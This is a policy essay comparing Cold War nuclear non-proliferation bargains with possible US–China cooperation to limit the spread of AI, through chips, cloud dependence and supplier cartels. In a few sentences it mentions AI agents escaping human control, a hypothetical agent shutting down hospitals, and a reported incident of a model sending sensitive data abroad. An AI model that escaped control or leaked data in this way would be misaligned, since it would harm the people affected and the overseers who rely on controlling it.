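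Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, made reducing the risk of nuclear war his top foreign policy goal, according to McDonnell, and sought a non-proliferation treaty for that reason. The official history of the American arms control agency, ACDA, dates the breakthrough in the treaty talks to the year beginning in September 1966. The United States gave up the shared fleet. The Soviet Union accepted NATO's existing arrangements, under which American warheads in Europe stayed in American custody in peacetime, some of them were intended for allied aircraft in a war, and allies had a forum to discuss nuclear planning.

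Alberque (2017) uses the negotiating record to show how the United States and the Soviet Union wrote this shared interest into law. They drafted Articles I and II of the NPT together to restrict what non-nuclear states could acquire while leaving NATO's arrangements alone. The PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, calls the outcome a "double compromise" because the American position was already a compromise between Washington and its allies. Moscow still thought NATO's arrangements broke at least the spirit of the treaty, but muted its criticism.

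The comparison with 1963 helps to explain why this bargain worked. Kennedy had wanted to know whether Khrushchev would act, or accept American action, against the nuclear programme of China, which still belonged to the Soviet camp. In 1966 Washington had only to drop its plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, and Moscow had only to tolerate the American nuclear weapons already in West Germany. There was no West German bomb programme to destroy. Rival powers that share a fear are more likely to agree on a policy when each can contribute by holding back.

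Such an interest can also fade. After the Cold War, Russia and China helped negotiate with Iran and supported sanctions on North Korea. Both have since turned to shielding these countries, according to the Quincy Institute. Russia began buying Iranian and North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, and China now imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020. Both now have more to lose by opposing proliferation, so they could change course without coming to favor it.

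### Criminals and terrorists as the common enemy

With AI, it is much less clear who both powers fear will acquire the technology. American and Chinese officials agree most readily about non-state actors. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had just exposed serious weaknesses in software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems.

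Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent's later talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng covered cyber and biological threats from non-state actors and AI agents that escape human control. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington had kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

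American and Chinese scholars have outlined what cooperation might involve. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, an exchange of information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency hotlines. Without common guidelines, a terrorist whom one country's models refuse to help can try the other's.

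Both governments share a real interest here, and it is easy to recognise because neither gains anything by equipping criminals. Only the first half of the condition is in doubt, and both governments appear to accept it. When the recipient is a state, the second half is also in doubt, because a state can be an ally or a customer, or can vote with its supplier at the United Nations.

The remedies differ as well. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the same essays, points out that the nuclear regime kept bombs from terrorists mostly indirectly, by controlling material and requiring governments to police their own territory. Zheng doubts this would work for AI, where models are cheap to use and commercial products spread them widely, and advises against any comprehensive regime of technology denial. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, wants cooperation to serve "global capacity-building,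 not technological exclusion". Both would limit the most dangerous uses of AI while helping more countries to have it. Such a policy could include every government, unlike collusion, which is meant to exclude some.

It is also not always possible to separate criminals from states. In October 2026 hackers broke into the internet-connected controllers of refrigeration systems in France and set off long defrosting cycles that spoiled food. *美财长发癫：法国冰箱坏了，找中国去* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, puts the damage at about 700 supermarkets and the public blood bank. This looked like the kind of attack on civilian life that both powers say they want to prevent. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Vows Tough Response to Freezer Cyberattack Blamed on Iran* (2026) reports that France blamed Iran and sought European sanctions. Iran denied responsibility.

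Bessent then said that the attackers had used a Chinese model. He offered no public evidence, and International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) found no independent support for the claim. A Chinese professor quoted in Yin's *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (2026) called for objective evidence and technical analysis instead of political accusations. The two governments had been discussing the threat as a common problem, but within days it had become a dispute about Chinese technology. The suspected culprit was also a state that supplies China with oil, so Beijing has a reason to doubt the accusation and little reason to help punish anyone.

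### Middle powers

If the two powers wanted to hold back other states, the obvious candidates would be countries with their own AI developers. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and the United Arab Emirates has published its Falcon models. Governments often support such companies to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers, a motive de Gaulle would have recognised.

It is hard to find a third state whose success in AI would hurt both Washington and Beijing. A stronger French model might take some business from American companies, but it would not draw the United States into a war, as a French bomb might have. China would lose even less, and could welcome a Europe that relied less on American technology. Emirati models that run on American chips bring Washington revenue and influence. No middle power is close enough to the lead to frighten both countries. Chan observes that American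 and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models and that the two countries have the most powerful computing clusters.

Iran and North Korea are different, since Washington would certainly like to deny them advanced AI. Sabin (2026) reports in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that researchers have found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. But Beijing now protects both countries in the nuclear field, even though it has far more experience of the danger there and a treaty that gives it a privileged position. It would be surprising if China took a harder line on their access to AI.

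### Anyone who builds superintelligence

A third possible target is any actor that tries to build superintelligence. Brundage and Werner assume that the United States and China both want humanity to survive, and that superintelligent systems might escape human control. If so, a reckless project in a third country would endanger both countries, and neither would gain by sponsoring it. Their shared interest in stopping such a project would then be stronger than any the superpowers had in the Cold War nuclear case.

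The same reasoning applies to the two great powers. A system that nobody can control is as dangerous in California or Hangzhou as in Paris. Governments that believed this would have to stop their own projects too, which would mean arms control, with or without collusion. They would collude without arms control only if each believed that both great powers could build superintelligence safely and that third states could not. Neither seems to think the other could do so safely. In June 2026 Bessent said the biggest AI risk facing the United States was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

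The new dialogue between the United States and China covers superintelligence, but it consists of exchanging testing practices and reporting incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow development. Neither government has proposed in these talks to stop a third country from building superintelligence.

### The competition to supply

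Both governments are meanwhile supplying AI technology to other countries, roughly as they and their predecessors supplied reactors in the 1950s. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size it would draw as much power as the enormous training run that Belfield considers possible by 2030. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

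These sales follow from a general policy. An executive order of July 2025 directed the government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In Lawder's report, Bessent described a similar aim for AI safety, which was to build American practices and values into the models "and then roll those out to the world".

China competes differently. Its companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and its diplomats offer developing countries training and a voice in setting the rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Bessent considers the open models a hazard. According to Brown, Bessent told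 the news outlet Axios in an interview that they were 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, had no guardrails, and could be imported anywhere in the world. Beijing also sees them as a way to win over countries offended by American export controls.

Washington and Beijing may each sell AI abroad partly because they expect the other to sell if they do not, and both might prefer that neither did. A mutual agreement could then help. But neither government talks as though it regrets the spread of its own technology. Washington counts each foreign customer as a success for American leadership, and Beijing presents wider access as a matter of fairness. Both still see an advantage in equipping their friends, and in the earlier worked example an advantage of 3 was enough to make the bargain worthless.

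The 1950s also give some reason not to treat this as permanent. The superpowers competed to supply reactors and still agreed on the NPT a decade later. Safeguards let them keep selling reactors while withholding bombs, so they never had to stop competing. The security conditions on the Gulf sales are an early attempt at something similar, though they do more to prevent chips from being diverted than to limit how the buyer uses them.

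### Whether danger would create the interest

Brundage and Werner expect the dangers of AI to bring the United States and China together. They argue that as the leaders advance the technology, others can copy it more easily, and the chance grows that someone will use it to engineer a disease. In their view, Washington and Beijing could reduce that chance more effectively together than apart. Brundage and Werner point to the Cold War, when the superpowers competed fiercely but still supported a nuclear nonproliferation regime.

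The nuclear record supports a narrower claim, that the superpowers turned against the bomb's spread only when nuclear-armed allies began to endanger them directly. Everyone knew after 1945 how dangerous the bomb was to the world in general, yet the superpowers spent much of the next two decades helping selected friendly states towards a bomb of their own.

Software has already caused harm of this more direct kind. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disabled computers in British hospitals and in Chinese universities and petrol stations. It relied on a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and the American and British governments attributed it to North Korea, a state under China's protection. Washington and Beijing still formed no joint policy against North Korean hacking. The damage was perhaps too mild to prompt one, since most victims recovered within days.

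An event with a better chance of changing minds would have to be much worse and hurt the supplier as well as its rival. A government friendly to Beijing might use a Chinese open model in an attack that spread to Chinese banks and power grids. The operators of an American-equipped data centre abroad might lose control of an agent that then shut down hospitals in the United States. Both governments would also need to agree on who was responsible, which they could not do over French refrigerators, and to believe that withholding chips or models would have prevented the event.

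Bessent thinks that a smaller shock has already had some effect. In the Axios interview that Brown reports, he said that Beijing had not realised how powerful its own open models were. He said one thing that helped change this was an incident in which one of those models, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he is right, China may become more careful about what its companies release. That would change how China treats its own industry and would affect third states only indirectly.

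Even after a severe shock, Beijing might refuse to join Washington against a third state, as Khrushchev did in 1963. China presents itself as the champion of countries that richer states have shut out of advanced technology, and helping Washington deny AI to one of them would damage that claim, however much that country had alarmed it. The 1966 bargain suggests a more promising form of cooperation, in which each power quietly declines to supply something and neither has to confront a friend in public.

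## Bipolarity and control over allies

The bargain of 1966 held because each superpower could ensure that its own allies complied. West Germany, for example, disliked the treaty that followed but signed it. Such control over allies, or bloc discipline, is easy to confuse with bipolarity, which means only that two states are far more powerful than all others. Bipolarity does not guarantee bloc discipline. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger than their respective allies France and China, but both allies still built the bomb.

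### What a patron can withhold

A patron gives its allies troops, a promise of protection, arms, reactor fuel and loans to build reactors. It can threaten to stop any of these, but some threats work better than others. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) argues that allies start seeking nuclear weapons when their patron's soldiers leave, or seem about to. If the patron then threatens to withdraw the rest of its protection, it confirms the fear that led them to seek the weapons.

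Lanoszka therefore puts more weight on economic and technological dependence. In the 1970s the United States supplied most of the uranium fuel sold outside the communist world, and its Export-Import Bank lent foreign governments money to buy American reactors. Washington could withhold fuel or a loan from an ally without suggesting that it would abandon that ally in a war.

### South Korea, 1974–76

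President Park Chung-hee's interest in a bomb followed an American withdrawal. In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would remove one of the two American infantry divisions in South Korea, cutting troop numbers from about 61,000 to 40,000. Park had sent some 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam and had expected better treatment. American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea, but they did little to reassure him. By 1972 he had a secret weapons programme, Project 890.

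Washington began to detect South Korea's nuclear weapons program in 1974, when Seoul sought nuclear technology abroad. The documents in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) show that Seoul was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Park had reportedly told journalists that he wanted bombs by 1977.

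The United States lobbied South Korea's nuclear suppliers before it confronted South Korea itself. A French official said that there was little money in reprocessing plants and that France would accept cancellation of the sale if the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs. Canada used its sale of a power reactor to South Korea to press President Park into ratifying the NPT in April 1975. Seoul also conceded that it needed American consent to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors.

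Ambassador Richard Sneider then asked Seoul to cancel the French plant. The acting foreign minister refused in September 1975, saying that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same without having joined the NPT. Sneider warned him that a loan for South Korea's next American reactor, Kori 2, was at risk. Seoul refused again in October. State Department officials proposed telling Seoul that the plant would cost it $249 million in reactor credits, according to a memorandum held by the National Security Archive. They also offered support for a reprocessing plant that several Asian countries would share.

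By 14 January 1976 the deputy prime minister had told Sneider that his government had come a long way towards giving in, according to the embassy's report to the US Department of State (1976). He asked the Americans not to rush and wanted assurances about what they would do for South Korea in return. Seoul gave up the French plant that year and kept its civilian reactors. Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had landed a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

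Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* holds that Washington also threatened to end the alliance. Lanoszka finds no document that shows an unambiguous threat of this kind, and notes that the accounts of one rest largely on interviews given many years later. The British ambassador's note of a conversation with Sneider mentions two lesser threats, to cut off economic aid and to remove American nuclear weapons from Korea. Lanoszka's reading seems safer and fits the rest of the episode, in which the Ford administration postponed further troop cuts while it pressed Park over the plant.

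"Knockout" was too strong a word. The nuclear programme was easy to abandon because it was at an early stage, and South Korean scientists were still breaking safeguards rules in the early 1980s. President Carter nearly undid the settlement in 1977 by ordering the withdrawal of all American ground troops, a plan he later dropped.

### Taiwan, 1972–88

Taiwan had even fewer allies to turn to, yet the United States took some fifteen years to stop its nuclear programme. President Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 gave Taiwan's government good reason to doubt American protection. Later that year, American intelligence concluded that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device. Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model India used to make the plutonium for its nuclear test.

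*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) describes how Washington repeatedly found signs of sensitive nuclear work in Taiwan, protested, and received a promise to stop. In 1973 it learned that Taipei was asking Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. An American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Taiwan's foreign minister said his government had dropped the idea. In 1976 the State Department had what it called conclusive evidence of a secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology, and Taipei promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Within months inspectors had found suspicious work at Taiwan's main nuclear institute. Washington demanded that the institute redirect its research towards producing power, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed. In 1978 there were signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme.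 Chiang gave another pledge, but complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Taiwan broke that pledge too. In January 1988 the CIA brought Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and an American informant, to the United States with his family. Chiang died the same month, and ABC 17 News reports that the Reagan administration took the opportunity to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui. American officials had found a hot cell, a shielded room where technicians can separate plutonium remotely. Taiwan dismantled it, shut down the Canadian reactor and signed a new renunciation.

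The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, after recognising Beijing, but in 1988 it still had enough influence to close the reactor. Taiwan bought its weapons from the United States and had nobody else to rely on against China, and this mattered more than formal membership of a bloc. Even so, Washington could not trust what a dependent government told it, so for well over a decade it had to keep inspecting and run an agent inside the institute.

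### Where control failed

South Korea and Taiwan were easier for the United States to control because both were vulnerable, had few alternatives, and had not got far with their nuclear programmes. Japan had much more to bargain with. It wanted to reprocess American-supplied fuel at a plant at Tokai. A 1972 agreement gave Washington the legal right to stop it, but in 1977 the Carter administration let the plant run for a two-year trial. Lanoszka cites two explanations: that Washington did not want to alienate Tokyo while Soviet forces were building up in the region, and that Carter would not risk the alliance over the issue. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

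France could do without American help. It had its own nuclear industry and sold nuclear technology to others. Moscow's nuclear aid gave it strong leverage over China, but after withdrawing that aid, it had little left with which to threaten Beijing.

Israel and Pakistan show that a patron may have leverage over an ally and decide not to use it. In 1968 the Johnson administration considered making the sale of Phantom fighters conditional on Israel's signing the NPT, then sold the aircraft without the condition. Washington did try to stop Pakistan, pressing France in August 1976 to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan also had smuggling networks, and after 1979 Washington gave priority to the war in Afghanistan. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, count it as a success that the United States made deals in which both governments agreed not to advertise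 their arsenals, which is a much lower standard than keeping an ally from getting the bomb.

Moscow's record with its European allies looks better. By Lanoszka's count, only one of seven Warsaw Pact members had considered acquiring nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with five of fourteen NATO allies. The exception was Romania. It turned down a Soviet reactor that came with Soviet control of the fuel, and instead bought from Canada, France and the United States.

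The American record suggests that bloc discipline was strong over weak allies with no alternative to American support, but unreliable over allies that were strong, useful or politically close.

### Polarity, rivalry and the sellers

The outcome in most of these cases depended on whether another supplier would sell. *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (Gheorghe 2019) starts from this point. It divides the market into buyers that want a weapons capability, suppliers that compete for sales, and "thwarters", the great powers that try to regulate the trade. The more suppliers there are, the more easily a buyer can play them off against each other. If a buyer has ten possible suppliers and sets four of them bidding at a time, it can choose among 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210 different groups. With five suppliers, it can choose among only five groups.

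India used the rivalry between the superpowers skilfully. In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging a research reactor near Bombay, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then left the Americans guessing what the Soviets had offered. India ended up with better technology, better finance and looser conditions than it would have got from a single seller.

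The great powers can stop a technology from spreading by forming a cartel whose members all refuse the same sales. Gheorghe argues that their success depends on how many great powers there are and how intensely they compete over security. In a world with two great powers, each can watch and pressure the suppliers in its own camp. But if the rivalry is intense, each has reasons to undermine the other's efforts.

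| Great powers | Rivalry between them | Control over suppliers | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slows down |
| One | None | Very strong | Levels off |

To test them, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She divides the record into three periods. From 1945 to 1974, when two great powers were intense rivals, seven states acquired nuclear weapons. From 1975 to 1990, when the rivalry was milder, two did. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up. The turning point was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the superpowers began to organise in 1975, after India's test.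 France and West Germany opposed joining but gave in to pressure from both Washington and Moscow. A patron therefore has to control the allies that sell nuclear technology as well as those that buy it. South Korea lost its plant partly because France was willing to give up the sale.

The pattern fits, but three periods make a small sample, and two of the seven early nuclear states were the superpowers themselves. The dating of the rivalry is also open to question, since the superpowers negotiated the NPT during years that Gheorghe classes as ones of intense rivalry. Relations became very bad again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet a specialist she quotes points out that the two kept running the suppliers' group without interruption. Perhaps a cartel needs a calm period to get started, as the superpowers had in the milder years of the 1970s, but can then survive a good deal of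 hostility.

### Is AI bipolar?

The production of leading AI models is bipolar. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. Computing power is more lopsided. The United States had about three quarters of the total capacity in a data set of large AI clusters that Epoch AI published in 2025, and China had about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. These figures are more than a year old in a fast-moving field, and the data set covered only part of the world's clusters. But the gap between second and third place was wide enough that a few large projects elsewhere would not close it.

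The answer also depends on how one counts. If one counts by location, the planned campus in Abu Dhabi will add to the Emirates' share. If one counts by who designs the chips, most of the world's AI capacity is American, including much of the capacity in other countries, and the field looks closer to one great power with a strong challenger. China looks stronger if one counts models, because its companies do a lot with fewer chips.

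General power is distributed differently. Anderson and colleagues cite an index of the resources a state needs for a conventional war, which gave China 23 per cent of the world total in 2016 and the United States 13 per cent. In the 1960s, when the United States was persuading West Germany not to acquire nuclear weapons, the American share was above 20 per cent. The United States may lead in AI by a wide margin and still have less general power to back its demands than it had then.

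In Gheorghe's scheme, AI in 2026 belongs in the second row of the table, which covers two great powers in intense rivalry. She would therefore expect the powers to have weak control over suppliers and the technology to spread rapidly. The new talks between Washington and Beijing might eventually move AI towards the fourth row, but so far they have not addressed the competition for foreign customers.

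### Who answers to whom

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union each led an alliance, but China today does not. Its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 over Beijing's objections. Its other partners, such as Pakistan, Iran and Russia, trade with it or borrow from it but do not take its instructions. If Washington asked Beijing to take responsibility for its side's conduct in AI, it would be hard to say which countries that side included.

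The United States has allies that depend on it for defence. Many of them also trade heavily with China, far more than West Germany or Japan ever traded with the Soviet Union. The United States also has to offer them more than it once did to influence them. In 2023 it promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments, and in return South Korea restated the non-nuclear pledge it had already made. Anderson and colleagues describe this as having to "pay more" for the same result.

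Persuading such an ally to stay out of frontier AI would be even harder. The allies with the best chance of building a frontier model, such as France, Japan, South Korea and Britain, are in a position more like Japan's in 1977 than Taiwan's in 1976. They are rich and useful to Washington, and several are part of the chip supply chain that American export controls rely on. Each would also ask why it should hold back when the United States is selling advanced chips to the Gulf.

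Other countries belong to neither side and want to keep it that way. India has good relations with Washington, buys Russian arms and sits with China in the BRICS group of large emerging economies. The United Arab Emirates accepted an American condition that it would never enrich uranium, but in 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran, it announced that it no longer felt bound by this. France is an American ally, but in the 1970s President Giscard d'Estaing worried that the suppliers' cartel would make his country lose its rank as a nuclear-energy power, and a French government would probably feel the same way about a limit on its AI companies. All of these countries can do what India did in 1955 and let each side know that the other is interested.

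### Governments that do not own the technology

Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments owned, most of the leading AI models belong to private companies, as do the chips and data centres that run them. Before either great power can hold back a third state, it has to restrain its own companies, whose customers, investors and foreign offices give them reasons to resist.

The contrast is not total, because private firms sold much of the civilian nuclear technology. Gheorghe can treat each country as a single supplier because a firm needed its government's approval to export. Even so, an American company, Vitro International, contributed to the design of India's reprocessing plant at Trombay, apparently without needing a licence. When governments wanted to stop a sale, they could usually afford to compensate the firm. Saint-Gobain, for example, wanted its costs back for one small plant. Foreign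 sales are a large part of Nvidia's and Microsoft's business, and no government could compensate them in the same way for giving those up.

Beijing probably has more control over its companies than Washington does, since it can give orders that an American company would challenge in court. But China would lose influence abroad as well as revenue if it ordered its companies to stop publishing models. Each government would also struggle to tell whether the other was trying to restrain its companies. If a Chinese company released a dangerous model after the two had agreed to hold such models back, Washington would suspect that Beijing had allowed it. Beijing would likewise suspect Washington if American chips turned up where they should not be. In the nuclear case, by contrast, a reactor or an enrichment plant could hardly leave a country without its government knowing.

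Private ownership makes government control easier in one respect, because a handful of companies run most of the world's large commercial data centres. A government that can regulate those companies has leverage over thousands of their customers at once.

### Dependence in place of blocs

This suggests a reply to the objection about missing alliances. South Korea and Taiwan gave in because of what they stood to lose, and Taiwan did so in 1988 without any treaty. A country that runs its banks and ministries on American cloud services, trains its models on American chips and relies on American forces for its defence may be just as exposed, even if it is not a formal ally. For example, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirates are not a treaty ally of the United States, and they chose the American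 supplier because its technology was better.

Cloud services resemble reactor fuel in that the customer depends on a continuing supply, which the provider can cut off at any time. Chips that a customer has already bought are more like a reactor that never needs refuelling. They lose value as newer ones appear, but they keep working after a dispute with the supplier.

The threat is also blunt. In 1975 Washington put one loan at risk over one plant. Cutting off a country's cloud services because one of its companies was training a forbidden model would also stop hospitals and payment systems, so an ally might reasonably doubt that any president would do it. Even so, the possibility already gives governments a reason to build their own data centres or keep a Chinese alternative ready.

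The nuclear trade, where the United States has lost most of its market, shows how much an alternative supplier matters. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, the United States supplied four, while Russia and China supplied 19. In 2014 it wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium. Russia was willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions, as was Japan, a close US ally, and Washington settled for a statement of intent.

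Dependence of this kind also gives the United States far more power than it gives China. An American supplier can withdraw a service, but a country that has downloaded a Chinese model needs nothing further from China to keep using it. Beijing could ask its companies to stop publishing new models, but it would have little leverage over the countries already using the old ones, so it could not promise Washington much about how they would behave.

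## Control over the key technology: nuclear fuel then, chips now

A threat to cut off supplies works only if the customer has nowhere else to buy. Vietnam could turn to Russia for reactors in 2014, but Taiwan had no other supplier in 1988. Two great powers control a technology when a state they refuse cannot get it from anyone else in time or at a price it can afford. Being able to make the technology is not enough, because others may make it too.

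### Serial and parallel supply

Supply is serial when a product must pass through several stages, so a refusal at any one of them stops the buyer. It is parallel when suppliers are interchangeable, so the buyer is stopped only if all of them refuse.

Suppose that a chip needs four stages, each in a different country, and that each government independently refuses a particular buyer with probability 0.5. The buyer succeeds only if all four agree. The chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, so the buyer is blocked about 94 per cent of the time. Now suppose that four countries each sell complete enrichment plants and that each independently refuses with probability 0.9. The buyer is blocked only if all four refuse. The chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which is lower than in the chip case even though each country is more likely to refuse.

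Both results assume that the governments decide independently. Real governments watch what the others do, hear from the same lobbyists and often depend on the same patron. At the extreme, all four always make the same decision.

| Chance of blocking the buyer | Decide independently | Always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Four indispensable stages, each refusing half the time | 94% | 50% |
| Four interchangeable suppliers, each refusing nine times in ten | 66% | 90% |

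Parallel suppliers therefore gain a lot by coordinating. In a serial chain, coordination can do harm, because if every government follows the same patron, all the stages open at once when that patron changes its mind. A patron may still be worth having if its pressure makes each government much more likely to refuse.

### Reactor fuel and its sellers

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. In the 1960s, utilities outside the communist world that wanted this fuel usually had to buy enrichment from the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose three huge plants dated from the weapons programme. The Soviet Union supplied its own allies and generally took back the spent fuel, which denied them the plutonium in it. Britain and France had much smaller enrichment plants, so the superpowers came close to a duopoly, each supplying its own camp.

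This gave them more control over nuclear electricity than over nuclear weapons. A state could make plutonium for a bomb without enriched fuel by running a heavy-water reactor on natural uranium and separating the plutonium from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. Israel did this with a reactor from France, and India with one from Canada.

By the early 1970s the United States was losing control even over the supply of fuel for power reactors. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through Urenco, and France founded a second European consortium, Eurodif, in 1973. The Soviet Union began selling enrichment to Western European utilities, competing with the United States in its own market. Then in July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran out of enrichment capacity and stopped signing new contracts. It also made some existing foreign orders conditional,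 including the fuel for Brazil's first power reactor.

In June 1975 Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, together with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. The Ford and Carter administrations objected but could not get West Germany to cancel the deal, although West Germany did insist on international safeguards. France was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan in the same years. Because American companies would not sell such plants, European firms could win reactor orders by including them, and this competition was bringing the most dangerous equipment onto the market.

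### India's test and the London group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. Canada had supplied a reactor and the United States the heavy water for it, and India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. For the suppliers this was worse than an open breach, because it meant that their ordinary contracts did not rule out a bomb.

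Washington had until then been relaxed about the treaty. In 1969 President Nixon ordered his government not to pressure other countries to ratify it. *The Smiling Buddha effect* shows how quickly this changed. Five days after the test, Kissinger commissioned a review of American policy on the NPT. Washington then pressed customers to ratify the treaty and tried to get suppliers to agree on common rules. Moscow also acknowledged that proliferation was destabilising, and supported export controls and a suppliers' group.

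Canada put the firmest pressure on customers. It made uranium for Italy and a reactor for South Korea explicitly conditional on ratification, whereas Washington only let the Italians and Japanese believe that their supplies were at risk. The article attributes the difference to America's many alliances, which made it harder for Washington to be blunt. Canada's role fits poorly with any account in which the superpowers do all the enforcing. It had neither nuclear weapons nor a bloc to lead, but it had leverage because it sold what Italy and South Korea needed.

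A suppliers' agreement was harder to reach. France had stayed outside the NPT, so rules made among the treaty's members would not bind one of the main sellers. In April 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan therefore began meeting privately in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington and Moscow took part as fellow suppliers with much the same aim, even though Saigon fell to Soviet-armed forces that same month. Moscow attended partly because it hoped to restrain West Germany's nuclear sales.

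By January 1976 the seven supplier states had agreed that anyone who bought listed nuclear goods must accept IAEA safeguards on them, renounce any explosive use and pass them on only under the same conditions. The suppliers promised only "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. France and West Germany blocked a stricter rule requiring safeguards on everything nuclear in the buying country, and the group adopted it only in 1992. But France announced in December 1976 that it would export no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same six months later. France abandoned its sale to Pakistan in 1978. West Germany's contract with Brazil survived, but the reactors were delayed and most were never built.

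The superpowers thus never had a monopoly over the means of making a bomb. They had a near-monopoly on enriched reactor fuel for perhaps fifteen years, but it was already ending when they most wanted to use it. In its place, sellers agreed to refuse to export the same things, which moved the superpowers from the left-hand column of the table towards the right. This agreement also had gaps. In the mid-1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, which then had less need of the French plant.

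### Four governments in the chip chain

Control over chips starts from a much stronger position than control over nuclear fuel did. Nuclear suppliers had to coordinate because a buyer could choose among them, whereas much of the chip supply chain is already a sequence of stages that are all needed to make a chip. Outside the United States, the indispensable stages are mainly in four places.

The Netherlands has the most complete monopoly, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML has never shipped one to China. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which it sells to China, though the Dutch government has required licences for the more advanced of these since 2023. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), China provided 33 per cent of the company's €32.7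 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. The Netherlands therefore risks a lot of money if it restricts sales for the sake of another country's policy.

Japanese companies make roughly nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, and Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the machines that coat wafers with it. Since July 2023 Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rule does not mention China. Exporters get easier terms for some forty friendly destinations and must apply case by case for the rest, so the rule already covers many third states.

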